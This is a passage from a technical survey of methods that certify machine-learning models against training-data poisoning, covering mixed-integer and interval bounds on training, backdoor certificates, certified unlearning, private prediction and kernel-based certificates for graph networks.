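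A tighter forward pass doesn't always give a tighter box. Lorenz and colleagues, who introduced this example, use a network without biases, and both methods give its six weights the same limits after the first step. Each weight's gradient has an input or a hidden activation as a factor, and the attacker can set that factor to zero, so the gradient can be zero whether or not the loss is active.

### One step per program

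MIBP-Cert, which Lorenz and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025, bounds the weights with a box after every step. It solves two programs for each weight, one for the lowest possible new value and one for the highest. These programs share the same constraints and differ only in their objective. A network with 102 weights therefore needs 204 programs per step.

Each program includes the weight update, so the box can shrink, which it never can with interval subtraction. After training, further programs check whether one class has the highest score everywhere in the final box. If no class does, the method abstains.

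Lorenz and colleagues compared certified accuracy on Two-Moons, with an attacker who can shift every training example:

| ε | Abstract Gradient Training | FullCert | MIBP-Cert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83.8% | 83.9% | 83.3% |
| 0.001 | 82.3% | 82.2% | 82.0% |
| 0.01 | 69.0% | 71.5% | 81.4% |

Exact steps make no difference until ε reaches 0.01, where they gain about 10 points. The comparison with FullCert isn't quite equal, because FullCert's results come from the earlier paper, which used 1,000 training examples, while MIBP-Cert used 100. For Abstract Gradient Training, Lorenz and colleagues trained new models in an equivalent setup.

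The MIBP-Cert paper also reports much more stable training than FullCert, based on a standard deviation between seeds of 0.06 against 11.2 at ε = 0.01. The two numbers are probably in different units. With 200 test points, accuracy moves in steps of half a percentage point, so a spread of 0.06 points would require nearly every seed to give the same accuracy. If 0.06 is a fraction, the spread is 6 points, which is still smaller than FullCert's. But at ε = 0.0001, MIBP-Cert would then have the larger spread, at 5 points against 3.6.

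On two other small datasets the gains over FullCert vary:

| Task | ε | FullCert | MIBP-Cert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers, two species | 0.1 | 88% | 100% |
| | 0.2 | 76% | 92% |
| | 0.3 | 20% | 40% |
| Iris flowers, three species | 0.01 | 68% | 72% |
| | 0.02 | 64% | 68% |
| Breast-cancer diagnosis | 0.001 | 83% | 94% |
| | 0.01 | 38% | 51% |

The Iris test sets contain only 25 flowers, so each difference in the three-species task amounts to a single flower. The breast-cancer result is more convincing because it uses 100 test cases. Lorenz and colleagues suggest that the large number of features in that data (30) gives the attacker more control, which would explain why accuracy falls so quickly as ε grows.

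### Are the bounds stable?

The three-feature model is a counterexample to Lorenz and colleagues' claim that exact steps keep the bounds stable. They saw no divergence in their experiments, but the runs may have been too short to show it. Training on Two-Moons typically took 5 to 10 passes, and each pass was a single step because all 100 training points fit in one batch. After 10 steps, the box in the three-feature model has a radius of 1.32η, while the true radius is 1.10η. That difference would be easy to miss, but after 100 steps the box is 100 times too large.

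### Constraints that no box can express

The program can represent any change to the data expressible as linear, bilinear or logical constraints. For example, it can allow measurements to be too low but not too high, or exempt one class from tampering. It can also handle missing survey answers, which are usually encoded as a list of 0s with a single 1 marking the chosen answer. For a missing answer, the program can require every entry to be 0 or 1 and the entries to add up to 1. A box only requires each entry to lie between 0 and 1, so it also allows a list of all 1s, which would mean the respondent chose every answer.

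Lorenz and colleagues applied such constraints to a health poll of 714 adults over 50. The model predicts how often someone visits a doctor, in three categories, from 14 answers about topics such as health, sleep and employment. The uncertainty comes from missing or biased answers in the training data, not from an attacker.

| Assumption about the training data | Predictions certified stable | Certified accuracy |
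|---|---|---|
| All answers are accurate | 100% | 56.3% |
| Missing mental-health answers could be any answer | 98.6% | 56.3% |
| All missing answers could be any answer | 95.8% | 53.5% |
| Mental-health answers may be one level too good | 91.5% | 50.7% |

These percentages are out of 71 test respondents. One, three and six predictions are uncertified in the last three rows. The final row is the most demanding because every respondent who reported anything above the lowest level could have been too optimistic. Even there, 65 predictions can't change. However, the model is only 56.3% accurate, so it may not rely much on these answers.

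### What a single step costs

On Two-Moons with the smallest ε, MIBP-Cert took 19 seconds per pass, averaged over the first five passes. FullCert took 0.01 seconds and Abstract Gradient Training 0.04. Lorenz and colleagues say that the time roughly follows the number of weights, but their measurements for one pass at ε = 0.01 grow much faster:

| Weights | Time for one pass |
|---|---|
| 27 | 0.75 s |
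| 52 | 1.24 s |
| 102 | 4.79 s |
| 152 | 27.7 s |

The last increase of about 50% in the number of weights makes the run almost six times as long.

The effects of batch size and ε also compound. The run with batches of 10 and ε = 0.01 took 4 branches. Raising only ε to 0.1 increased the count to 36, raising only the batch size to 100 increased it to 116, and raising both increased it to the 174,552 branches. The solver therefore does worse with large batches, which help interval methods when the number of poisoned examples is fixed.

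### Several steps per program

In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin and colleagues write the whole training run as one mixed-integer program and offer several ways to make it easier to solve. One is to split the run into windows and bound the parameters with a box at the end of each window. Another is to relax the constraints, which keeps the bounds valid but makes them looser.

Relaxing the switches lets them take any value between 0 and 1. An attacker with a budget of one flipped label can then flip two labels halfway, and a ReLU can be partly on.

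Relaxing the products means replacing each c = a·b with linear inequalities. If a and b are never below their lower limits a_L and b_L, then (a − a_L)(b − b_L) cannot be negative. Multiplying this out gives

c ≥ a_L·b + a·b_L − a_L·b_L,

and the other combinations of limits give three similar inequalities, known together as the McCormick envelope. At the midpoint of both ranges, they allow c to differ from the true product by the half-width of a times the half-width of b. For two factors in [0.9, 1.1] this error is only 0.01, but for two factors in [−1, 3] it is 4. The relaxation therefore gets worse as the weights become more uncertain. It also needs a separate variable for each product and each example in the batch, so the program becomes simpler but much bigger.

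With both relaxations, the result is a linear program, which solvers can handle in polynomial time. Sosnin and colleagues tested all the combinations on their 10-weight classifier with one possible label flip. The table gives the total width of the final weight intervals, with the running time in brackets:

| Steps per window | Both relaxed | Only switches relaxed | Only products relaxed | Exact |
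|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 311.3 (1.1 min) | 296.4 (1.2 h) | 207.5 (6 min) | 198.5 (5 min) |
| 3 | 275.4 (1 min) | 244.8 (8 h) | 78.2 (10.5 h) | 79.0 (15 h) |
| 5 | 243.7 (1.4 min) | 233.5 (8.5 h) | 55.8 (16 h) | 52.2 (15 h) |
| 7 | 228.5 (1.8 min) | 220.7 (7 h) | 65.5 (19 h) | 65.1 (19 h) |
| 14 | 207.7 (2.6 min) | 201.9 (9 h) | 16.6 (2.5 h) | 15.3 (54 min) |

Plain interval bounds took 2.2 seconds and gave a width of 339.7. Covering more training steps in one program helps a great deal, but only if the switches are kept as integers. If they are relaxed to allow fractional values, even a program for all 14 steps does no better than solving each step exactly on its own.

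Relaxing the products loses almost no precision here, but this may not hold for neural networks. In a linear classifier with clean features, the only unknown products involve a label or a hinge switch. Labels and switches take only two values, the ends of their ranges, where the McCormick inequalities are exact. In a network with hidden layers, both factors of a product can lie anywhere within their ranges.

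Solving all 14 steps at once was faster than solving windows of three, five or seven, probably because the full program starts from known weights, so choosing the flipped label determines everything that follows. A later window starts from a wide box of possible weights, and the solver has to consider every weight vector in it. Some solves also hit their one-hour limit. With windows of three steps, the exact program gave a wider result than its relaxation (79.0 against 78.2), which could not happen if the solver had finished.

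This test problem is small enough to check by brute force, because allowing at most one flip among 128 points gives only 129 possible datasets. Sosnin and colleagues retrained the model with every possible flip and found that each limit from the full program was tight, meaning that some flip reaches it.

### Keeping more than a box

Between windows, the certifier can also keep a polytope, a region whose flat sides need not line up with the axes of the individual weights. To build it, the certifier chooses some sums or differences of weights and bounds each with its own pair of programs.

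In the three-feature model, good choices are the sum of the three weights and the difference between each pair. An exact step shrinks the old uncertainty in the sum to 74% of its size and that in each difference to 98%, so neither can grow without limit. After 100 steps solved one at a time, the sum is known to within 1.15η and each difference to within 8.7η. With eight more programs per step, these limits together keep every weight within 6.2η, compared with 564η for the box; the true limit is 5.7η.

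It is hard to know which combinations of weights to track. A network with 102 weights has 5,151 pairs, and the useful combinations may involve more than two weights. Sosnin and colleagues describe polytopes but report results only for boxes. Their larger poisoning experiments, on household power, retinal scans and steering angles, use plain interval bounds.

### How the two groups see each other's work

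Lorenz and colleagues say that Abstract Gradient Training cannot handle categorical features or complex constraints, and they credit only MIBP-Cert with stable bounds. Sosnin and colleagues call the work of Lorenz's group a subset of their own more general approach. They say that Lorenz's method handles only bounded changes to all training examples, and that each program covers only one training step.

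Both groups compare their newest method with an older version of the other's. Lorenz and colleagues compare theirs with the 2024 interval method from Sosnin's group, while Sosnin and colleagues cite a 2024 preprint of MIBP-Cert, then called BiCert. The published MIBP-Cert can also limit how many examples the attacker alters, and the full program from Sosnin's group could include the constraints from the health poll.

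The lasting difference is that MIBP-Cert always bounds the parameters with a box after every single step. Like the interval methods, it therefore can't carry a limit on changes to the whole dataset from one batch to the next. Lorenz and colleagues claim support for such a limit only when every batch is the full dataset.

### The whole run in one program

In February 2026, Sosnin and colleagues published the first method for gradient-based training that they describe as both sound and complete. It puts the altered data, every training step and the final test into one program, with no box anywhere. Each test example has a switch for the predicted class, and the solver looks for the dataset that causes the most errors. (The printed objective adds up correct predictions instead, apparently another slip.)

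Counting errors in this way can give a tighter bound than certifying each test example separately. Separate certification counts an error for every example that some attack can flip, even if no single attack can flip them all. The joint program counts only errors that one dataset can cause together.

The solver uses branch and bound, which tracks two numbers. The first is the number of errors caused by the best feasible solution found so far, where a feasible solution is a setting of all the variables that satisfies every constraint. Because the constraints reproduce training, such a solution is a working attack, consisting of a poisoned dataset and the model it produces. The second number, the dual bound, is a proven upper limit on how many errors any dataset can cause. The solver computes it by relaxing the problem in each region it hasn't yet ruled out and taking the largest result.

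Suppose there are 40 test examples, the best attack found so far causes 6 errors, and the dual bound is 9 errors. The attacker can then reduce accuracy to 85%, and no attack can reduce it below 77.5%. As the solver continues, it may find a better attack or lower the bound. Once the two numbers are equal, the attack is optimal and the certificate is exact.

With boxes between the steps, the programs can still give a valid certificate, but a solution to one step's program need not correspond to any attack, because it may start from a corner of the box that no dataset leads to.

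Anyone can check an attack by training on the poisoned data, but the dual bound is harder to check because it depends on a solver that uses rounded numbers and allows tiny constraint violations. The mixed-integer program also allows either setting of a switch whose input is exactly zero, whereas real software always uses the same setting.

### Helping the solver

Sosnin and colleagues speed up both halves of the search. To find attacks, they take the best poisoned dataset so far, swap a few poisoned examples for clean ones, and retrain on many such variants at once on a graphics processor. This avoids the time general solvers spend exploring weights that the data already determine.

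To lower the dual bound, they tighten the limits on the final scores. Doing this separately for each test example would require solving two hard programs per example. Instead, they bound the score of one imaginary input that can lie anywhere in a region containing all the test inputs. This takes only two programs and gives limits that hold for every test example. One can also group the test examples, for instance by class, and solve two programs per group.

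The program needs another change when the attacker can replace training examples with arbitrary ones. If every example can take any value, the limits for all of them are loose, including those the attacker leaves alone. The improved program keeps the original examples fixed and adds n new ones for the attacker to design. Switches select which originals the new examples replace, so only the new examples have loose limits.

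The team tested these measures on 80 Iris flowers, eight of which the attacker could replace. Tighter limits brought the dual bound down faster but hardly improved the attacks. The retraining search found strong attacks quickly, and adding it substantially shortened the time needed to prove optimality.

### How far exact certification reaches

The program can describe networks with hidden layers, but all the experiments use a single linear layer. The training sets have 80 to 320 examples, and each problem has a time limit of one hour on eight processor threads.

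On Halfmoons, with 100 training points and 40 test points, the solver proved optimality only for attacks with fewer than six flipped labels. For larger budgets it still returned a valid certificate, but with a gap between the attack and the bound. For up to about four flips, the retraining search can find the optimal attack without the solver by trying every possible set of flips, about 4 million for 100 points. Allowing a fifth flip raises this to about 79 million. The exact program has therefore gone only slightly beyond brute force on this task.

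It handled a much larger budget on a regression task predicting diabetes progression. The attacker could shift 50 of the 320 labels by up to 0.5 and wanted to keep the training loss high throughout. The optimal attack made the loss oscillate instead of settling. The larger budget was probably manageable because this problem has a simpler structure. With squared error, a linear model and clean features, the weights at every step depend linearly on the labels, so the training constraints contain no products of unknowns and no hinge switches.

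Sosnin and colleagues report that earlier incomplete methods certify 0% of the test examples in all of these settings. They attribute this to the small datasets, in which each altered example has a large influence. Even if the solver runs out of time, their own bound is at least as tight as the bound from any incomplete certificate used to set the program's initial limits. But the interval methods gave useful results on datasets with thousands or millions of examples, for which nobody has yet solved the exact program.

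## From bounds on the weights to guarantees about predictions

To certify the prediction at a test input x, one has to bound the network's output at x for every weight vector in the box [θ_L, θ_U]. Every reachable model lies in the box, so if all models in the box give x the same label, all reachable models do too. Computing these bounds is ordinary inference-time certification, except that the weights are intervals instead of numbers. The problem had already come up for Bayesian neural networks, which have a probability distribution over each weight rather than a single value. Sosnin and colleagues cite work from 2020, co-written by Matthew Wicker of their group, in which both the inputs and the weights vary.

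This step takes much less compute than the training before it, because it needs one forward pass rather than thousands of training steps. A developer can run it on each query as it arrives or, as Lorenz and colleagues point out, on a whole test set to measure how robust the model is.

### Comparing class scores

The simplest check bounds each class's score separately. It certifies the label if the lowest possible score of the predicted class is at least as high as the highest possible score of every other class. The check can fail even when the label cannot change.

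Suppose a network's last hidden unit h lies between 1 and 3 at the test input, because the weights before it are uncertain. Class A has the score a·h with a ∈ [1.9, 2.1], and class B has the score b·h with b ∈ [0.9, 1.1]. The score of A then lies in [1.9, 6.3] and that of B in [0.9, 3.3]. These intervals overlap, so comparing them cannot certify the prediction. They overlap because A's lowest score is computed at h = 1 and B's highest at h = 3, although both classes use the same h. Bounding the difference between the scores, (a − b)·h, avoids this problem. Since a − b lies in [0.8, 1.2], the difference lies in [0.8, 3.6], which is always positive, so the network always predicts A.

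The gain disappears if h is known. With h = 2, A scores at least 3.8 and B at most 2.2, so the smallest lead is 1.6 by either method. Subtracting first therefore helps only if the classes share an uncertain quantity. In a fine-tuned network whose early layers are frozen, the inputs to the first retrained layer are known exactly when the test input is clean. If that layer is also the last, the simple check gives the same smallest lead as subtracting first.

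Some applications can tolerate more than one label, so Sosnin and colleagues use a set of safe outputs for each input. They rule out a class if its highest possible score is below the lowest possible score of some other class, and they certify the input if all remaining classes are safe. In their example, a car may mistake a lane marking for a person, but not the reverse.

Even exact bounds on each weight can fail to certify some safe predictions. In the half-moons experiment with one flipped label, each bound from the full mixed-integer program was a value that some flip produced. When Sosnin and colleagues drew the decision boundaries of all the poisoned models, they still found a small gap between the region these boundaries crossed and the region without certificates. The gap arises because the box formed by the bounds combines the highest value of one weight, from one flip, with the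 highest value of another, from a different flip. Maximising the score difference at x directly in the training program would avoid this, but it would require new programs for every test input, each as large as the whole training run, whereas a single box works for all inputs.

### Letting the test input vary too

The certifier can also cover backdoors, or poisoning combined with adversarial examples, by replacing the test input with a box and propagating it through the network together with the box of weights. The training bounds stay the same, provided they cover the attacker's changes to the training data.

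Uncertainty in the weights and uncertainty in the input multiply. Suppose a model's score is w·x, and poisoning can raise w from 1 to 1.2. Changing the input by 0.5 then moves the score by up to 0.6 instead of 0.5, so poisoning that enlarges the weights makes the model more sensitive to triggers.

Real backdoors usually rely on one trigger pattern for all inputs. The certificate allows a different change for each input, so it has to rule out ordinary adversarial examples too. It therefore can't hold at an input where the unpoisoned model already has an adversarial example within the same limits.

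In Sosnin and colleagues' experiment with a retinal-scan classifier, the inference half of the problem limited the backdoor certificate first. They used the same ε for the poisoned training scans and for the trigger. The certified accuracy on inputs with triggers fell below 50% at ε = 0.009, even when the attacker had not altered any training data. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is a little over two grey levels in an 8-bit image. Without poison, the box contains only one weight vector, so this is an inference-time certificate for a fixed model. With clean test inputs, by contrast, the attacker had to alter about 500 scans per batch, at ε = 0.02, before the certified accuracy fell to the model's accuracy before fine-tuning.

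Sosnin and colleagues conclude that the model is highly susceptible to adversarial inputs. That may be true, but their bounds are incomplete, so failing to prove robustness does not show that an attack exists. They also note that tighter verification at inference time would give stronger guarantees. There is some reason to expect this, because one network in the 2026 verification competition had a certified accuracy of 66% on the ten-class CIFAR-10 task at ε = 2/255, or about 0.008. However, its developers had trained it for certification, and the verifier used branch and bound. A verifier for the poisoned case would also have to handle products of weights and activations that are both uncertain.

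Some methods certify against backdoors without a box around the weights. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch et al., 2024) does this for sufficiently wide networks, and other methods add random noise to the training data.

### One dataset against many test inputs

An attacker at inference time can alter each test input separately, but a poisoner has to choose one dataset, and the one model trained on it has to fail on all the inputs the poisoner wants to attack. Certifying each input separately doesn't take this constraint into account.

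The toy procedure with the averages shows the difference. If the attacker can delete one of its six training examples, the threshold is 4.75, 5 or 5.25. Take two test inputs, 4.9 with true label 0 and 5.1 with true label 1. A threshold of 4.75 mislabels 4.9, and a threshold of 5.25 mislabels 5.1, so neither input has a certificate and the certified accuracy is 0%. But none of the three thresholds mislabels both inputs, so the accuracy is at least 50% whatever the attacker deletes.

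An attacker who can instead shift each test input by 0.2 can move 4.9 to 5.1 and 5.1 to 4.9, changing both labels. Against this attacker, certifying inputs one by one gives as tight a bound as certifying them together.

In general, Sosnin and colleagues bound the attacker's success in two steps. They replace the possible datasets with the box, and then they take the worst case separately for each test input:

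worst average over datasets ≤ worst average over the box ≤ average of the worst cases over the box.

In the toy example all the loss occurs in the second step, because no threshold between 4.75 and 5.25 gets both labels wrong.

The same thing happens with bounds on the mean squared error. Suppose a poisoner can shift all of a regression model's predictions by the same amount, up to 1 in either direction. On two test inputs, the unpoisoned model predicts 1 too much and 1 too little. Bounding each error separately allows both to grow to 2, which gives a mean squared error of 4. But a shift that increases one error reduces the other, so the true maximum is (2² + 0²)/2 = 2. Sosnin and colleagues bound the squared error separately for each test example, which probably accounts for part of the looseness in their regression results.

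A collective certificate treats all the test inputs together. In *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (2022), Chen and colleagues compute one for bagging, which trains many models on samples of the data and lets them vote. Suppose there are three models and three test inputs, and the attacker can corrupt one model. Each input gets two right votes and one wrong vote, with a different model wrong each time. The attacker can change the result for any one input by corrupting a model that gets it right, so the certified accuracy is 0% when each input is certified separately. But corrupting a model does not affect the two right votes on the input it already gets wrong, so one of the three results always stays correct, and the collective certified accuracy is one third.

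Finding the attacker's best choice is hard when there are many models and inputs. Chen and colleagues say their certificate requires solving an NP-hard problem, which takes a lot of computation. The certificate also treats the individual models as black boxes, and they expect that using the models' architecture would improve it.

Later work includes the training procedure in the joint calculation. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) derives exact collective certificates against label flips for sufficiently wide networks. The exact program by Sosnin's group also gives a collective certificate, since it counts the errors that a single poisoned dataset can cause at once. The group's interval method certifies inputs one by one because collective certificates take more computation.

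A collective certificate bounds how far an attacker can reduce a model's overall accuracy, but it doesn't identify which predictions are safe. In the toy example, the model always gets at least one of the two inputs right, although neither prediction is guaranteed on its own. A patient who wants to rely on one diagnosis therefore needs a certificate for that input.

### Predictions that survive deletion

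The same bounds are also useful when there is no attacker. If someone asks a company to delete their data, the company may have to remove that data's influence from its models. One approach, SISA, trains an ensemble of models on separate parts of the data. After a deletion request, it takes the affected model offline and partly retrains it.

Sosnin and colleagues suggest computing, during training, bounds on the weights that hold if up to n examples are removed. For each later query, the company checks whether the prediction is certified stable. If it is, retraining without the deleted examples would give the same label, so the company can answer without retraining. In the toy procedure with n = 1, the company could keep answering queries about the input 4, but not about 4.9. Once more than n examples have been deleted, it would need to retrain and compute new bounds.

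Other certified unlearning methods mostly bound how far the unlearned model's weights can be from those of a model retrained from scratch without the deleted data. This bound does not directly show whether the two models make the same predictions. Some of these methods also estimate the effect of a deletion with a linear approximation, which can be inaccurate for neural networks. Bounds on the weights themselves avoid both problems, although they apply to a training rerun that uses the same seed and leaves gaps where the deleted examples were.

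According to Sosnin and colleagues, the system could stay online "with no risk to user data privacy" if every query has a certificate. This can only apply to people who see nothing but the labels, because the weights still depend on the deleted data and the exact scores may too. If the system declines to answer queries without certificates, its refusals could also reveal information, because the bounds were computed from the original dataset. The proposal has not yet been tested on a deployed system.

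### Less noise for private predictions

Differential privacy limits what an observer can learn about any one training example. In its simplest form, it requires that replacing one example changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of exp(ε_priv). (The usual symbol is ε, but here ε stands for the size of a feature change.) Private prediction achieves this by adding random noise to each answer rather than during training.

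For a classifier that outputs 0 or 1, the standard method adds noise from a Laplace distribution of scale 1/ε_priv to the output and returns 1 if the sum is above 0.5. The scale is based on the global sensitivity, the most that replacing one training example could change the output, which is 1 here. With ε_priv = 1, the noise changes the answer about 30% of the time, even for an input whose label hardly depends on the training data.

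It would be tempting to add noise only where a replacement can actually change the label. But the amount of noise would then reveal information about the data. Smooth sensitivity solves this by reducing the noise gradually as the dataset gets further from one where a single replacement matters. For a decay rate β, it is

the maximum over n of exp(−βn) · Aⁿ,

where Aⁿ is the largest change that one further replacement can cause after n replacements.

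A training-time certificate bounds this quantity directly. If the label is stable under up to n′ replacements, then after n < n′ replacements one more cannot change it, so Aⁿ = 0. For n ≥ n′, Aⁿ is at most 1. The smooth sensitivity is therefore at most exp(−βn′). The mechanism draws its noise from a Cauchy distribution with scale 6 exp(−βn′)/ε_priv, where β ≤ ε_priv/6.

For ε_priv = 1 and β = 1/6, the noise changes the answer with the following probability:

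| Replacements under which the label is certified stable | Chance that the noise changes the answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 47% |
| 10 | 37% |
| 20 | 13% |
| 30 | 2.6% |
| 50 | 0.09% |

The Cauchy distribution produces extreme values more often than the Laplace distribution, so the new method is worse than the standard method without a certificate. It overtakes the standard method's 30% when the certificate covers 13 replacements. Stricter privacy requires far larger certificates. With ε_priv = 0.1, the label would have to be stable under about 440 replacements to reach 2.6%.

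Sosnin and colleagues say that any upper bound on the smooth sensitivity can be used to set the noise. This seems too general, because a bound that jumps when one example changes could itself leak information. Their plain interval bounds don't have this problem if one tries every n in turn. After one example is replaced, the box for n − 1 replacements lies inside the old box for n, so the certified number changes by at most one. This limit isn't guaranteed for a solver that times out on some datasets but not on others.

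The experiments tested interval bounds on three tasks with two classes each: artificial clusters of points, retinal scans, and film reviews. The language model GPT-2 turned each of 40,000 reviews into 768 numbers, which were then used to train a small network. For the scans, the privacy guarantee covered only the 7,754 drusen scans added in fine-tuning. Accuracy stayed close to that of the noise-free model at values of ε_priv up to ten times smaller than the standard method needed. The gains were largest for the well-separated clusters and the large set of reviews. There is no gain near a decision boundary, because replacing very few examples can change the label.

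These results compare two ways of adding noise to one model's predictions. Sosnin and colleagues acknowledge earlier evidence that private prediction tends to give a worse balance of privacy and accuracy than private training, which adds noise during training. Private training also incurs its privacy loss only once, while the privacy loss from private prediction generally adds up over many queries.

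## Certifying the end point of training instead of its path

For the one-weight model, naive interval bounds on the path of training reached a radius of about 1,378 after 100 steps. But one can work out where this model ends up without following any steps. Its loss is lowest where the gradient θ − y is zero, so training ends at θ = y, and if the label lies between 0.9 and 1.1, so does the final weight. The model with three correlated features works the same way. At its optimum all three gradients are zero, which gives three linear equations with the solution

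θ₁ = 3.46c₁ − 1.54c₂ − 1.54c₃,

and likewise for the other two weights. If each c can be off by η, θ₁ can be off by about 6.5η. The box drawn after every step had a radius of 564η after 100 steps.

The shortcut works only if training reaches the optimum. After 10 steps, the one-weight model's weight lies between 0.59 and 0.72, so a certificate for weights between 0.9 and 1.1 would cover none of the models that training could have produced by then. The optimum also has to be unique, or all optima have to give the same predictions. A neural network usually has many points where the gradient is zero, and the path determines which one training reaches. If both conditions hold, the initial weights and the order of the data don't affect the result, so the certificate isn't limited to one random seed.

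### Convex models

Finding the worst attack is a two-level problem. The attacker chooses the dataset that does the most damage, and for each dataset, training produces the weights with the lowest loss. If the loss is convex, any weights that satisfy the optimality conditions (in the simplest case, a gradient of zero) are a global optimum. One can therefore replace the training problem with these conditions and get a single optimization problem over both the data and the weights.

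The single problem can still be hard to solve. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) avoids most of the difficulty by using only one consequence of optimality, namely that no other model has a lower total loss on the training data. In its setting, an attacker adds up to pN poisoned points to N clean ones. The developer deletes every point outside a feasible set F, for example because it is an outlier, and trains a linear classifier on the rest.

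Take any fixed model θ. The trained model's total loss on the clean and poisoned points is at most θ's total loss on them. Losses are never negative, so the trained model's loss on the clean points alone is no higher than its total. And the worst the attacker can do to a fixed θ is to add pN copies of the feasible point on which θ has the highest loss. So for every θ,

average clean loss of the trained model ≤ average clean loss of θ + p · (highest loss of θ on any point in F).

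Suppose θ has an average clean loss of 0.03 and a loss of at most 0.2 anywhere in F. With p = 0.3, the trained model's average clean loss is at most 0.09. The hinge loss is at least 1 on every misclassified example, so the trained model misclassifies at most 9% of the clean examples.

Any θ gives a valid bound, but some bounds are tighter. The algorithm looks for a θ that gives a tight bound by repeatedly finding the worst feasible point and adjusting θ to reduce the loss there. These points also form an attack, which shows how much tighter the bound could be.

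The bound holds only approximately for test loss, because it assumes that the loss on the clean training data is close to the test loss and that the filter doesn't delete clean points that matter. Computing the bound also requires clean data, so Steinhardt and colleagues recommend it for assessing defences at the design stage, not for guaranteeing the performance of a deployed model. The bound limits the average loss but doesn't certify individual predictions.

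"Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks" tests a filter that is given the true centre of each class and deletes points too far from it. On MNIST 1/7 and a set of dog and fish photographs, the certified error was at most 7% and 10% even with 30% poison, and none of the attacks tried raised the actual error above 4%. On 25,000 IMDB reviews, 3% poison raised the test error from 12% to 23%. These reviews have 89,527 features, one per word, and many are irrelevant, which gives an attacker many ways to construct harmful points inside F.

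A real filter has to estimate the class centres from data that may already contain poison. The attacker can shift the estimated centres so that the filter accepts points it should delete. With 30% poison, this attack raised the error on MNIST 1/7 to 40%, compared with the 7% certified for the filter that knew the true centres. With up to 5% poison, Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify both image datasets.

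For non-convex losses the bound is no longer valid, because the attacker might steer training into a bad local minimum, where the trained model's total loss can be higher than θ's. But convexity also makes the learner vulnerable, because a convex loss keeps growing as an example gets further onto the wrong side of the decision boundary, so a few extreme points can outweigh many ordinary ones. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018), by the same three researchers, shows that a learner that minimised the number of errors would not have this weakness. The best model for the clean data gets at most all the poisoned points wrong, so the learner could make at most that many extra errors on the clean data. However, the number of errors is not a convex loss, and minimising it is computationally hard in general.

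### Wide networks as kernel machines

For very wide neural networks, one can get around the lack of convexity by analysing a convex model that makes the same predictions. This model is a support vector machine (SVM), which scores a test input t by a weighted vote of the m training examples:

score(t) = Σ yᵢ αᵢ Q(t, i).

Each training example i contributes its label yᵢ, which is +1 or −1, to the prediction for t. This contribution is weighted by Q(t, i), the example's similarity to t, and by αᵢ, which training sets between 0 and a limit C.

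The right similarity measure here is the neural tangent kernel. For two inputs, it is the dot product of the gradients of the network's output with respect to its weights, averaged over random initial weights. It is high if the weight changes that raise the output at one input also raise it at the other. The kernel stays fixed during training if the network is infinitely wide and starts from suitably scaled random weights. If the network also trains with the hinge loss and a penalty on large weights in the last layer, its final predictions match the SVM's.

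Training an SVM is a convex problem, so its optimality conditions describe the result completely. Let mᵢ be yᵢ times the score of training example i. Each example is in one of three states:

| Weight αᵢ | Condition on mᵢ |
|---|---|
| 0 | at least 1 |
| between 0 and C | exactly 1 |
| C | at most 1 |

Two binary variables per example select its state, so the conditions can be written as a mixed-integer program. For a test input that the clean model labels +1, the solver minimises the input's score, and a minimum above zero certifies the label. The program contains no training steps, so its size depends only on the number of labelled examples.

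For label flips, yᵢ becomes a third switch. Every product in the conditions then has a switch as a factor, so linear constraints can express it exactly. The certificate in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* is therefore sound and complete for infinitely wide networks.

Feature changes are harder because they alter the kernel. It depends on the features through inner products, and shifting every feature of xᵢ and xⱼ by up to ε changes their inner product by at most

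ε · (‖xᵢ‖₁ + ‖xⱼ‖₁) + ε²d,

where ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in x and d is the number of features. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* uses such limits to put an interval around each kernel entry, and the program lets all the entries vary independently. Really they all come from the same altered features, so this certificate is incomplete. Comparisons with actual attacks showed that it is tight for small changes and looser for large ones. It also has no budget for how many examples the attacker picks. The developer names the examples that might be corrupted, and the certificate allows all of them to change at once.

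### Results on graphs

Both papers apply their certificates to graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a network by combining each node's features with those of its neighbours. These tasks suit the method because they often have few labels. The two-class version of Cora-ML, a network of scientific papers, has 1,215 unlabelled nodes but 20 labelled ones, so certifying against label flips takes 60 switches.

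With one of the 20 labels flipped, the certified accuracy was 79.1% for APPNP, a graph network that spreads predictions along the links, 52.8% for GraphSAGE, another common graph network, and 22.7% for an ordinary network that ignores the links. With four flips, no model had any certified predictions. The feature certificates showed a similar advantage for graph networks, and some predictions remained certified even when the attacker could slightly alter every labelled node.

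The collective certificate gives very different results because the attacker must use a single set of flips against all the predictions at once. For a standard graph network, on samples of 50 nodes, the share of predictions that the attacker could not change was 86.4% with one flip, 55.6% with two and 46.8% with three. With four flips, it was still above 40%, while the node-by-node certificate had reached zero. For two of the architectures, a fifth flip reduced the share by only 0.8 percentage points. The cause of this plateau is unknown.

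According to the paper on label flips, checking every possible attack is infeasible beyond one or two flips. That seems too pessimistic for the two-class tasks. There are only 6,196 ways to flip at most four of 20 labels, and fitting an SVM to 20 examples takes very little time. The program is more useful with more labels or classes, but *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts its limit at 100 to 200 training labels.

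### What the kernel leaves out

Real networks have finite width. The bound on the difference between the outputs of a network of width w and those of the SVM shrinks in proportion to ln(w)/√w, and it holds with a probability that approaches 1 as w grows. Increasing the width from 100 to 10,000 units per layer makes the bound only five times smaller.

Sosnin and colleagues object that the kernel description is exact only at infinite width and may give incomplete guarantees for real networks. The guarantees may also be unsound. Suppose the SVM's score at a test input can fall no lower than 0.05 under any allowed attack, so the label is certified. If the real network's score can differ from the SVM's by 0.1, an attack might still change the network's label. Certifying the network itself would require showing that the SVM's lowest possible score exceeds the largest possible difference between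 the two scores, for every dataset in T(D) at once. The experiments in both papers certify only the infinite-width limit.

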